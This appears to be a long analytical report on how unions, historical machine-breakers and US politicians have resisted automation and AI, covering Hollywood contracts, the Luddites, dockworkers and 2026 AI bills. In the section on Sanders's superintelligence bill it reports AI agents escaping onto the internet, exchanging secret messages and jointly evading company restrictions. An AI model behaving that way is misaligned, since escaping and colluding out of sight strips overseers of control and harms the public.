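If the union and the studio can't agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and ask for more in damages than a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. For a one-day part, a month's delay would usually cost the studio far more than hiring an actor.

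The studio has ways around the clause. Nobody has defined "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts. The definition also seems to exclude a shopkeeper with an AI-generated body and a human voice, in which case the studio could avoid the clause by paying a voice actor. SAG-AFTRA did not get the simpler deterrent that people in Hollywood expected it to seek, a "Tilly Tax" equal to the wages a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept such a payment for something they were not yet doing.

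The company that built the video model has not signed the contract, so it owes no notice, wages or damages, and it can train a better model while the studio and the union argue about the shopkeeper. It loses a sale if the studio decides not to use the model, but casting is a small market for a company that also sells to advertisers, software firms and the general public.

### Terms on training data

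Writers approved a four-year contract in April by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that a studio notify the guild in writing when it sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available commercial AI system on members' scripts (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a confidential meeting to discuss the deal, including "remuneration, if any".

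A studio can license scripts for AI training without anyone's consent and doesn't have to share the money. It doesn't have to give notice if it trains a system for its own use or licenses scripts to an affiliated company, and the notice rule doesn't cover developers that copied scripts without a licence. The actors accepted a nearly identical clause. Directors also won some transparency about training licences and an employer-funded skills programme, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers.

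Actors got further with advertisers. SAG-AFTRA reported that their 2025 commercials contract bars the use of performers' data to train AI without their consent. Generating a performance with a replica costs one and a half times the normal session fee, and other terms are meant to remove the financial advantage of using synthetics. The contract does restrict training, but it binds the companies that make the adverts, not developers that collect finished adverts from the internet.

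### Video games

Video-game performers struck for 11 months, mainly over AI, and in July 2025, 95 per cent of those voting approved the resulting contract (The Star, *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*, 2025). The contract runs to October 2028. Employers must get a performer's specific consent for each use of a digital replica and say in advance whether the game will generate speech live during play. They pay by the line, counting roughly ten words as a line, and must report within 90 days of a game's release how they used replicas (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*). Performers can also suspend consent to new material during a strike (ScreenHub, *SAG-AFTRA has ratified its 2025 Video Game Agreement*).

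These rights apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) points out that a studio could apparently use a performer's likeness to create something unrecognisable and owe nothing. A voice blended from several actors might count as unrecognisable. The firm also expects more producers to use AI to save money, because the contract leaves the price of some replicas open to negotiation. The strike gave performers a say over copies of themselves, but it may also have made it easier for game companies to adopt AI, by showing them how to do so legally.

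### Campaigns in Britain

Equity, the British performers' union, asked film and television members in December 2025 whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. Of 7,746 eligible members, 75 per cent voted, and 99 per cent of those said yes, according to Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*. The indicative ballot tested members' willingness but did not authorise industrial action. Refusing to be scanned also demands much less of an actor than striking, since the actor can keep filming.

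Equity was negotiating with Pact, which represents British producers and described the talks as "constructive" (Rumney, 2025, *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*). When the Americans ratified their deal in June, Equity said it would accept nothing below that standard (Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*). By November it had an offer that protects performers' digital likenesses and includes safeguards for human creativity (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Equity calls these the first collective AI protections in British film and television. The offer also raises rates on the biggest films by 24 per cent, so a vote for it is not purely a vote on AI. Equity recommended that members accept the offer, and they had until 30 November to decide.

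British musicians and authors have also campaigned to change the law on AI training. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest at a government proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons rejected the requirement each time, and the resulting act, passed that June, only required ministers to publish reports on the subject.

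### Why office workers can't easily copy them

SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members bargain with a single alliance that represents the major studios and streaming services. One contract therefore sets the terms for most of the industry, and one strike can stop most of its production. The public knows the strikers' faces, so they get press coverage that few other workers could expect. Performers also have something distinctive to withhold, because a copy of an actor's voice is recognisably hers. A model trained to reconcile accounts doesn't resemble any particular accountant, and an accountant's employer probably owns the spreadsheets she made at work.

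Office workers are spread across many thousands of employers, and only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. To get the actors' terms, staff at an insurer would usually have to win a union election, negotiate a first contract and threaten a strike that would benefit rival insurers. Even then, the contract would do little for graduates the company never hired.

The WGA's AI clauses don't guarantee how many writers a studio will employ, and the union attributes part of the strain on its health fund to a contraction in the industry that has reduced the number of writing jobs. Dockworkers have bargained for much stricter limits on machines. The Hollywood unions mostly accepted the technology and negotiated terms for its use, although SAG-AFTRA has also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which covers much more than film work. The unions now have to wait until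 2030 to renegotiate their main contracts. The studios proposed the four-year term, a year longer than usual, for stability.

### Whether copyright claims slow training

Of creative workers' common demands, only consent and payment for the use of copyrighted work would directly affect frontier training. So far it has mostly led to payments for past copying. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated ones was not. In September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. It kept its models, and in the same month announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors, so the settlement, though expensive, was no obstacle to its next training run.

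A law requiring every copyright owner's consent would be more disruptive, particularly for models that generate music and video, because some artists would refuse at any price and others would be hard to trace. But the largest developers could buy licences from publishers, record companies and studios with huge catalogues, and much of a language model's later training is practice on tasks, which needs far less copyrighted text. The law would most hurt small developers and open projects with no money for licences. I expect it would make frontier training more expensive and perhaps delay some models, without limiting how capable they become. Writers and actors who received a share of the licence fees would also have a reason to want the training to continue.

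## What worker resistance did to earlier machines

Unlike the Hollywood unions, some earlier workers tried to keep a machine out of their trade altogether, by smashing it, striking against it or refusing to supply what it needed. Several groups delayed a machine's adoption in their area, in one case perhaps for decades. There is far less evidence that any of them slowed invention.

### The Luddites

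In 1811, knitters around Nottingham began breaking stocking frames in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice said to have smashed one with a hammer. Workers in other trades in Yorkshire and Lancashire took up the name, though their complaints were different. Most of the violence was over by the end of 1812, though attacks recurred until 1816.

The knitters' main complaint was about pay. According to *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006), their chief target was the wide frame, on which women and apprentices could make cheap stockings from flat cloth. Frame-breaking twice led Nottingham's hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, to agree to better rates in 1811. But the hosiers could not make their competitors do the same, and the attacks resumed.

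In Yorkshire, the shearing frame itself threatened to end the trade of the croppers, who trimmed finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. According to a reference article from the publisher EBSCO, skilled workmen and small workshops had kept such machines out since the mid-eighteenth century. Old laws helped them until Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. By early April 1812, most of the small workshop owners near Huddersfield who had bought shearing frames had either dismantled them or seen them smashed.

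The large mills held out against the attacks. On 12 April a crowd attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and Cartwright and a guard of soldiers opened fire, fatally wounding two attackers. The small owners did not reinstall their frames, but the large mills kept theirs and could finish cloth more cheaply. By one contemporary count, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817.

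Lancashire weavers attacked factories that used power looms. One firm at Middleton gave up its looms after two attacks, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses, and a crowd burned down a mill near Bolton that held about 170 of the looms. The attacks made little difference nationally. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

The government sided with the machine owners. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, notes that it deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and that July the House of Lords rejected a bill the knitters had lobbied for to regulate their trade. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

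The Luddites lost despite wide public sympathy. In Nottinghamshire nobody informed on them, and many small employers disliked the new machines as much as their workers did, because the machines favoured larger rivals. Hobsbawm concludes that the innovating manufacturers won by using the power of the state. Few of the Luddites' sympathisers could vote, whereas today's opponents of AI can, so the Luddites' defeat is weak evidence of what popular anger can achieve in a democracy.

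### Captain Swing

Farm labourers had more success resisting machines in 1830. Many earned up to half their winter income by beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. That August, labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and farmers across southern England soon received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties.

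Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys, then matched them to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with less clay bought more machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. Those parishes had been no more prone to unrest than others before 1830. Based only on the differences in machine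 numbers that soil explains, one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots from 1830 to 1832.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since the ordinary comparison gives a smaller figure of fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Part of the gap probably comes from missing records. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements, so each recorded machine may stand for several real ones.

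The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as only suggestive. If the same pattern holds for AI, anger will depend heavily on whether displaced office workers can find other jobs.

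The army put down the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences but commuted most of them; 19 men were hanged. Yet Hobsbawm judged the labourers' campaign the most effective of all the machine-breaking he studied. Their wage gains soon disappeared, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The abstract of an earlier draft of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article's main text omits this result, so it needs more support before anyone relies on it.

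Fear of the labourers may not have been the only reason. Labour was cheap and plentiful in the southern counties, which made a threshing machine less worth buying, and many farmers had not wanted one in the first place. The clerk to the magistrates at Hindon in Wiltshire reported that some had put their machines outside for the crowd to destroy. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates who had advised farmers to stop using them. The slowdown in patenting, if it was real, was local, since the number of patents granted each year in England more than doubled over the 1830s.

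### The musicians' recording ban

From 1 August 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, barred union members from making records. Musicians had been making the records that radio stations and jukeboxes played in place of live bands.

The record companies had stockpiled recordings in the preceding months. They also reissued old discs and recorded singers, who were not in the union, with choirs instead of orchestras. Decca settled in September 1943, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. By then Petrillo had defied an order from the National War Labor Board and a personal request from President Roosevelt.

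The union won a royalty on each record sold, which went into a fund that paid musicians to give free public concerts. The royalty compensated musicians but did not limit how many records a station could play. Even so, Congress soon restricted the union's power. A 1946 law made it illegal to force broadcasters to hire more musicians than they needed, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed funds that a union controlled by itself. A second recording ban lasted most of 1948 and ended with a similar fund under an independent trustee. Columbia launched the long-playing record that June, during the ban.

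The recording ban is the closest of these campaigns to writers' and artists' attempts to stop AI companies from training on their work. Record companies had enough old material to keep selling for more than two years, and AI developers also already hold enormous collections of text.

### Dockworkers since 1960

Dockworkers have had more success than any of these groups. On the West Coast, Harry Bridges's International Longshore and Warehouse Union decided that machines were coming anyway and bargained for compensation. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 let employers bring in machinery and cut the size of work gangs. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockers.

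The Vietnam War brought so much cargo that employers never needed to draw on the money set aside for guaranteed earnings, and the men eventually shared it out. But the agreement protected only the men already on the register, not the younger dockers on the secondary list, and employers could shrink the workforce by replacing fewer of those who retired, much as companies now reduce junior hiring. In 2008 the union went further and accepted fully automated terminals, and several have since opened at Los Angeles and Long Beach.

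East Coast dockers also traded smaller gangs for a guaranteed income in the 1960s, but their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), has lately taken a harder line. The ILA, which represents more than 85,000 workers, broke off contract talks in June 2024 because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using a gate that checked lorries in without union labour. On 1 October its members struck at 36 ports for three days, the first such shutdown since the 1970s. The strikers returned to work after employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, with automation left for further talks.

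The resulting contract, which members approved almost unanimously in February 2025, runs to September 2030. Its ban is narrower than the union's rhetoric and covers only fully automated cranes (Rojas, 2026, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*). Employers can still install partly automated equipment that needs a worker, once they have negotiated staffing with the union. In November 2025 the ILA met dockers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to plan joint resistance to automated ports.

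The contract keeps a type of crane out of ports on one side of the United States. It has little effect on the crane's development, because manufacturers can keep improving it for ports elsewhere. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, and Chinese ports have since built much larger ones. The crane will be better and probably cheaper when the contract expires.

### What made delay possible

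A small part of a port's workforce can stop a great deal of work. Rojas describes a port as a queue in which ships wait behind other ships when the cranes stop, and each hour costs more than the last. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen who control the terminal gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reported that they make up about 2 per cent of the workers there. Employers said that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo. *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (Schuler, 2026) reported that more than 110 trade associations were urging a settlement by 20 November.

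The Swing rioters had no such bottleneck. Each threshing machine stood on a separate farm, and the labourers were among the poorest workers in England. They seem to have succeeded because their employers were half-hearted about the machines. That may encourage opponents of AI in the workplace, where some managers are also reluctant, but it doesn't help against companies whose whole business is building AI.

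The government's position mattered in nearly every case. Laws against cloth-finishing machines helped the croppers until 1809, and after those laws were repealed, troops protected the mills. During the 2024 strike, President Biden declined to use his power under the Taft-Hartley Act to order the dockers back to work, and in December President-elect Trump publicly backed their opposition to automation. Petrillo's union won its royalty, but Congress then took away much of the union's power.

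How long a delay lasted usually depended on competition from elsewhere. Hobsbawm repeats a claim that fear of Norwich's weavers kept machines out of that city, and Norwich later lost much of its trade to mechanised Yorkshire. Ports are less exposed to such competition because cargo for New Jersey has to land nearby, although shipping lines can divert some of it to Canada at extra cost.

Hobsbawm observed that employers tended to introduce machines when trade was good and few workers felt threatened. By the next slump, new workers were running the machines, and the displaced workers could do little except attack from outside. American companies are adopting AI while unemployment is at 4 per cent. If the pattern holds, much of the anger will come after AI has become part of ordinary work.

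### How far the comparison holds for AI

Office workers lack the protection that geography gives to dockers, because a model that does their work can run in any country with a data centre. They also have no terminal gate to block. The people best placed to interrupt frontier training are the engineers at the AI companies and the electricians who build the data centres, and the electricians' union wants the work. Dockers also have a little influence over the supply of equipment. MarineLink noted that the record cargo at Los Angeles and Long Beach in September included equipment for AI data centres, though advanced chips usually travel by air.

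The workers in these cases fought over whether their own employers could use a machine, how many people would run it, or who would be paid. None of them tried to stop research, so their failure to slow invention doesn't prove that a campaign against frontier training would fail. A closer precedent is the traditional story that Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the first stocking frame in 1589 because it would ruin hand knitters. Lee took the invention to France, and after his death his workmen brought it back to England. By 1811 the English Midlands had thousands of these frames, and the knitters who became Luddites depended on them for a living.

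The American nuclear industry offers a better example for campaigners, although workers had little to do with it. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for almost thirty years. Public opposition, stricter safety rules, high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand all contributed. With no new plants to build, American companies had much less reason or money to develop better reactors. Obstructing the use of a technology can therefore slow its development, provided that customers have stopped paying and each new version needs a huge, expensive site that local people can see. Frontier AI needs such sites, but in 2026 it has plenty of customers and investors.

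## Populist politicians of the left and right on AI and jobs

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, has gone further against AI than any other prominent American politician. He first criticized it over job losses, and by September 2026 he was proposing a limit on frontier AI, with prison sentences for violations. His record is therefore a good test of whether concern about jobs leads to support for limiting AI.

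### Sanders and the hundred million jobs

In October 2025 Sanders's staff on the Senate committee that handles labour published a report estimating that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders gave some of the figures by occupation in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, a Guardian article from late 2025: 89 per cent of fast-food workers, 64 per cent of accountants, 47 per cent of truck drivers and 40 per cent of registered nurses. The figures are a weak forecast because the staff had used ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation AI could do, but they gave Sanders a number to cite. None of the report's remedies, which included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on robots, would have slowed the development of AI.

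The Guardian article lists questions for Congress. The first is who should control the technology, the second is about jobs, and the last is about the possibility of humans losing control of the planet. That December, Sanders called for a pause in AI development on CNN. Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, reported that Sanders's reason was what would happen to workers when there were no jobs for them.

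Sanders made the full argument in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The longest part was about jobs. He quoted OpenAI's charter, in which the company commits to building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and asked how people would find new jobs if there were none to find. He then discussed children's friendships with chatbots, loss of control over AI, and electricity. He answered the usual argument about China by saying that nobody should want to win a race to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet.

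At the end he announced a bill to ban new AI data centres. He said it would give the country time to make sure that AI benefits workers, is safe, and does not harm the environment or raise electricity prices. For at least one senator, then, concern about jobs worked as supporters of this route hope. It was the first reason he gave for slowing the development of AI, and not only its use.

### The data-centre moratorium bill

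Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill on 25 March. In the draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an AI data centre is any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. The term also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Nobody could build a new one or upgrade an old one until Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring that:

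- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity;
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and that spread the companies' wealth among the public;
- any data centre built or upgraded afterwards does not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, has the approval of the communities it affects, receives no government subsidy, and creates union jobs at prevailing wages.

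One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium in so many words.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. No government has found a way to prevent job displacement altogether, so on a strict reading the ban could last for decades even if safety research went perfectly. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could lift the ban with an ordinary law even if the conditions were unmet.

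The bill would constrain frontier training without forbidding it. Companies could keep training models at existing sites but could not upgrade those sites, and each new generation of models has tended to need more computing power than the last. Once the ban ended, the permanent rule would require a review of products before release, which would not cover a powerful model that a company kept for its own staff.

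Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated the objection that companies would build abroad. Their bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so American chipmakers would immediately lose most of their foreign AI sales.

The two sponsors emphasised different things. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published in March by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did not mention jobs. She complained that immigration agents were using AI to watch Americans, that people were making sexual deepfakes of women and children, and that data centres were raising electricity bills. The first safeguard in that announcement was meant to protect "the future of humanity". She introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces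 House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by her House office, the same passage refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability".

The industry also cited jobs in arguing against the bill. In the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, a spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid positions. The building unions agreed. On the day the bill was announced, Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber, and neither has passed it.

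### What prompted the superintelligence bill

That spring Sanders was still putting jobs first. His Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, began its list of harms with the tens of millions of workers AI could displace and ended it with human extinction.

In the summer Sanders put safety ahead of jobs. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. The letter does not mention employment and gives two other reasons for a pause. Researchers had just used AI to create new viruses, which in the wrong hands could lead to bioweapons, and OpenAI had lost control of the model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta had since found similar escapes by their own models. Sanders quoted each company's promises to stop or delay its work if it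 became too dangerous, and told them that the time had come to do so.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, describes the OpenAI incident at length. More than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a response to these events and a way to make the companies keep their promises, and did not mention layoffs, wages or unemployment.

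Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence, which means a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Development of "advanced" AI stops until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.
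- A new cabinet-level agency watches frontier systems throughout their life, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and enforces the ban.
- Companies that break the law lose the right to do business, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison.
- The United States seeks international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence.

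This is a full frontier limit, though the definitions would need work. The word "matches" sets the threshold at human level, well below what most people mean by superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. A regulator who took the summary literally might have to ban models already on sale.

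Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, had endorsed his bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The rival proposals were much milder. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in the House announced the same day, would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

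The most radical bill on frontier training therefore came out of a security failure. Sanders had been warning about loss of control since 2025, and job losses may have drawn him to the subject and won him an audience. But the job argument led to a bill for a construction moratorium, and he proposed a bill on models only after the agents escaped. The September bill also drops the jobs condition. Its pause ends when the regulator is ready, however many people are out of work, so unions have less reason to campaign for it than for the moratorium.

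### Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored bills on three parts of the problem, each with a Democrat. His line about AI and the working man did well in the Institute for Family Studies poll.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley introduced with Mark Warner of Virginia in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many jobs they had decided not to fill because of it. It would not stop employers from replacing workers with AI. If employers answered honestly, the bill would produce the first official count of jobs left unfilled because of AI, but New York's experience with layoff notices gives reason to doubt that they would.

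Hawley introduced his bill on frontier models two months earlier, with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. A developer would owe at least $1 million a day for releasing such a system untested, but not for training it. The tests would look for loss of control and use by hostile countries, and the department would also have to consider damage to labour markets. Of Hawley's legislation, this bill comes closest to combining his complaints about jobs and safety.

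The third bill, also with Blumenthal, would guarantee that data centres do not push up consumers' electricity rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (February 2026).

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now the host of a political podcast, holds no office. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI would destroy the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and predicted that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. In October 2025 he signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Like Sanders, he warns about job losses and supports limiting frontier AI development. Both men have opposed data centres, and the Associated Press reported that they attended the same AI conference in September 2026.

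In November 2025 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, attacked the idea of stopping states from regulating AI as a subsidy to Big Tech. He worried that states could no longer protect children from predatory apps, artists from copying, conservatives from online censorship, or communities from data centres that use their power and water. His list did not include job losses. In December he proposed state rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and a right for local governments to refuse large data centres. None of these proposals would have applied to a model trained outside Florida.

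### The Trump administration's resistance

Trump has mostly opposed AI regulation. In the summer of 2025, his allies in Congress tried to put a ban on state AI laws into his budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

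Trump backed the dockworkers against automated cranes in December 2024, but in March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI policy that favoured faster development. It again called for preempting state rules that impose "undue burdens", except laws protecting children, and for faster permits so that data centres could generate their own power, the Washington Examiner reported. The same week Trump appointed Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison of Oracle and 11 other business leaders to his council of science advisers. As of late September he was still resisting calls for more oversight, including from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, according to the Associated Press.

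Trump gave ground on electricity costs, persuading Google, Microsoft and other companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" not to pass their power costs on to households. Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then introduced a bill to turn the pledge into law. Hale (2026), in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, reported that a similar measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, passed the House in September by 417 votes to 3. The act is modest. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) explained that it makes state regulators consider requiring data centres to cover their own electricity costs, though regulators can still decide not to.

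| Politician | Main grievance | Remedy | Does it bind frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders with Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 | Lost jobs and billionaires' power for Sanders; surveillance, deepfakes and power bills for Ocasio-Cortez | Ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Indirectly, by limiting computing power |
| Sanders with Casar, September 2026 | AI escaping human control | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Yes |
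| Hawley | Harm to workers, dangerous models, power bills | Layoff reports, federal tests before release, protection from higher rates | No, though the tests would restrict release |
| Bannon | Lost entry-level jobs, power of technology companies | Prohibition on superintelligence | Yes, but he has no bill |
| DeSantis | Harm to children, use of power and water, loss of state authority | State rules on chatbots, local veto over data centres | No, except where a town refuses a site |
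| Trump | State rules and slow permits | Preemption, faster building, pledge on power costs | No |

The two entries that directly restrict AI training both concern superintelligence. The remedies aimed specifically at jobs are all disclosure rules, forms of compensation or conditions attached to something else.

Populists in other countries have also tended to favour giving people money. Beppe Grillo, the comedian who co-founded Italy's Five Star Movement, argued that machines were making paid work scarce and that the state should give people an income by right. The party won about a third of the vote in 2018 and introduced a "citizens' income" the next year, which was in practice a means-tested benefit. Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government later abolished it, and neither government tried to restrict automation.

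### The November 2026 midterms

Voters who turned against AI in November 2026 did so mostly by voting against data centres. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) cites J.P. Morgan Asset Management's count, in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development. A slightly later count by Labor Notes was similar. Ballot measures on any subject seldom win this consistently, but these were held only in places where residents already objected strongly enough to force a vote.

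Cameron treats the data-centre vote as a proxy for wider worries about the cost of living, and adds that fear for jobs fed some of the general opposition to AI. Electricity prices are the better-documented motive. Fortune reported that anger over them had already helped Democrats win in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. Higher bills, and the data centres that might be responsible, are also easier for voters to see than hiring that never happened.

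Races decided by AI and jobs are harder to find. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) noted in August that Sanders's approach was shaping how some candidates talked about AI, and Cameron reports that some who had supported data centres ran into trouble for it. Two Democratic governors preparing for 2028 also moved quickly. In the week before the Associated Press's report on 23 September, Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both measures came after the summer's escapes.

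Sanders wrote in his Wall Street Journal article that the AI industry had spent more than $185 million on politics by the spring. The best-known fund, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with over $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The first candidate it singled out was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores had sponsored a state bill that required frontier developers to publish safety plans and did not deal with layoffs. That choice suggests the donors were more worried about rules on models than about rules on workplaces. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

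Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote after the election that the AI buildout had been on the ballot "and it lost". She expected longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays for data centres, but noted that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance. A slowdown could also weaken the political pressure that comes from job losses. Cameron cites a Peterson Institute analysis by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, who describe one future in which regulation and public scepticism hold back the adoption of AI and keep its effects on employment manageable. Fewer people would then lose their jobs and have a reason to demand further limits on AI.

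### The permitting law

Less than a month after the election, Congress made data centres easier to power by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a law of nearly 500 pages on permits for energy and infrastructure. Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, introduced it in September with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later and promised the largest infrastructure boom since the interstate highways (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

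The act sets faster timetables for approving power lines, pipelines, solar farms and power stations. It narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit. Little of the text concerns data centres, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to getting AI sites running.

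Supporters of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) could tell voters worried about their bills that it requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their own electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from Heinrich's office that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. The White House also promised "more American jobs" in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Business groups and some unions welcomed the law.

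Opposition came from several directions:

- The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and Earthjustice Action objected to weaker environmental reviews and fewer chances to sue.
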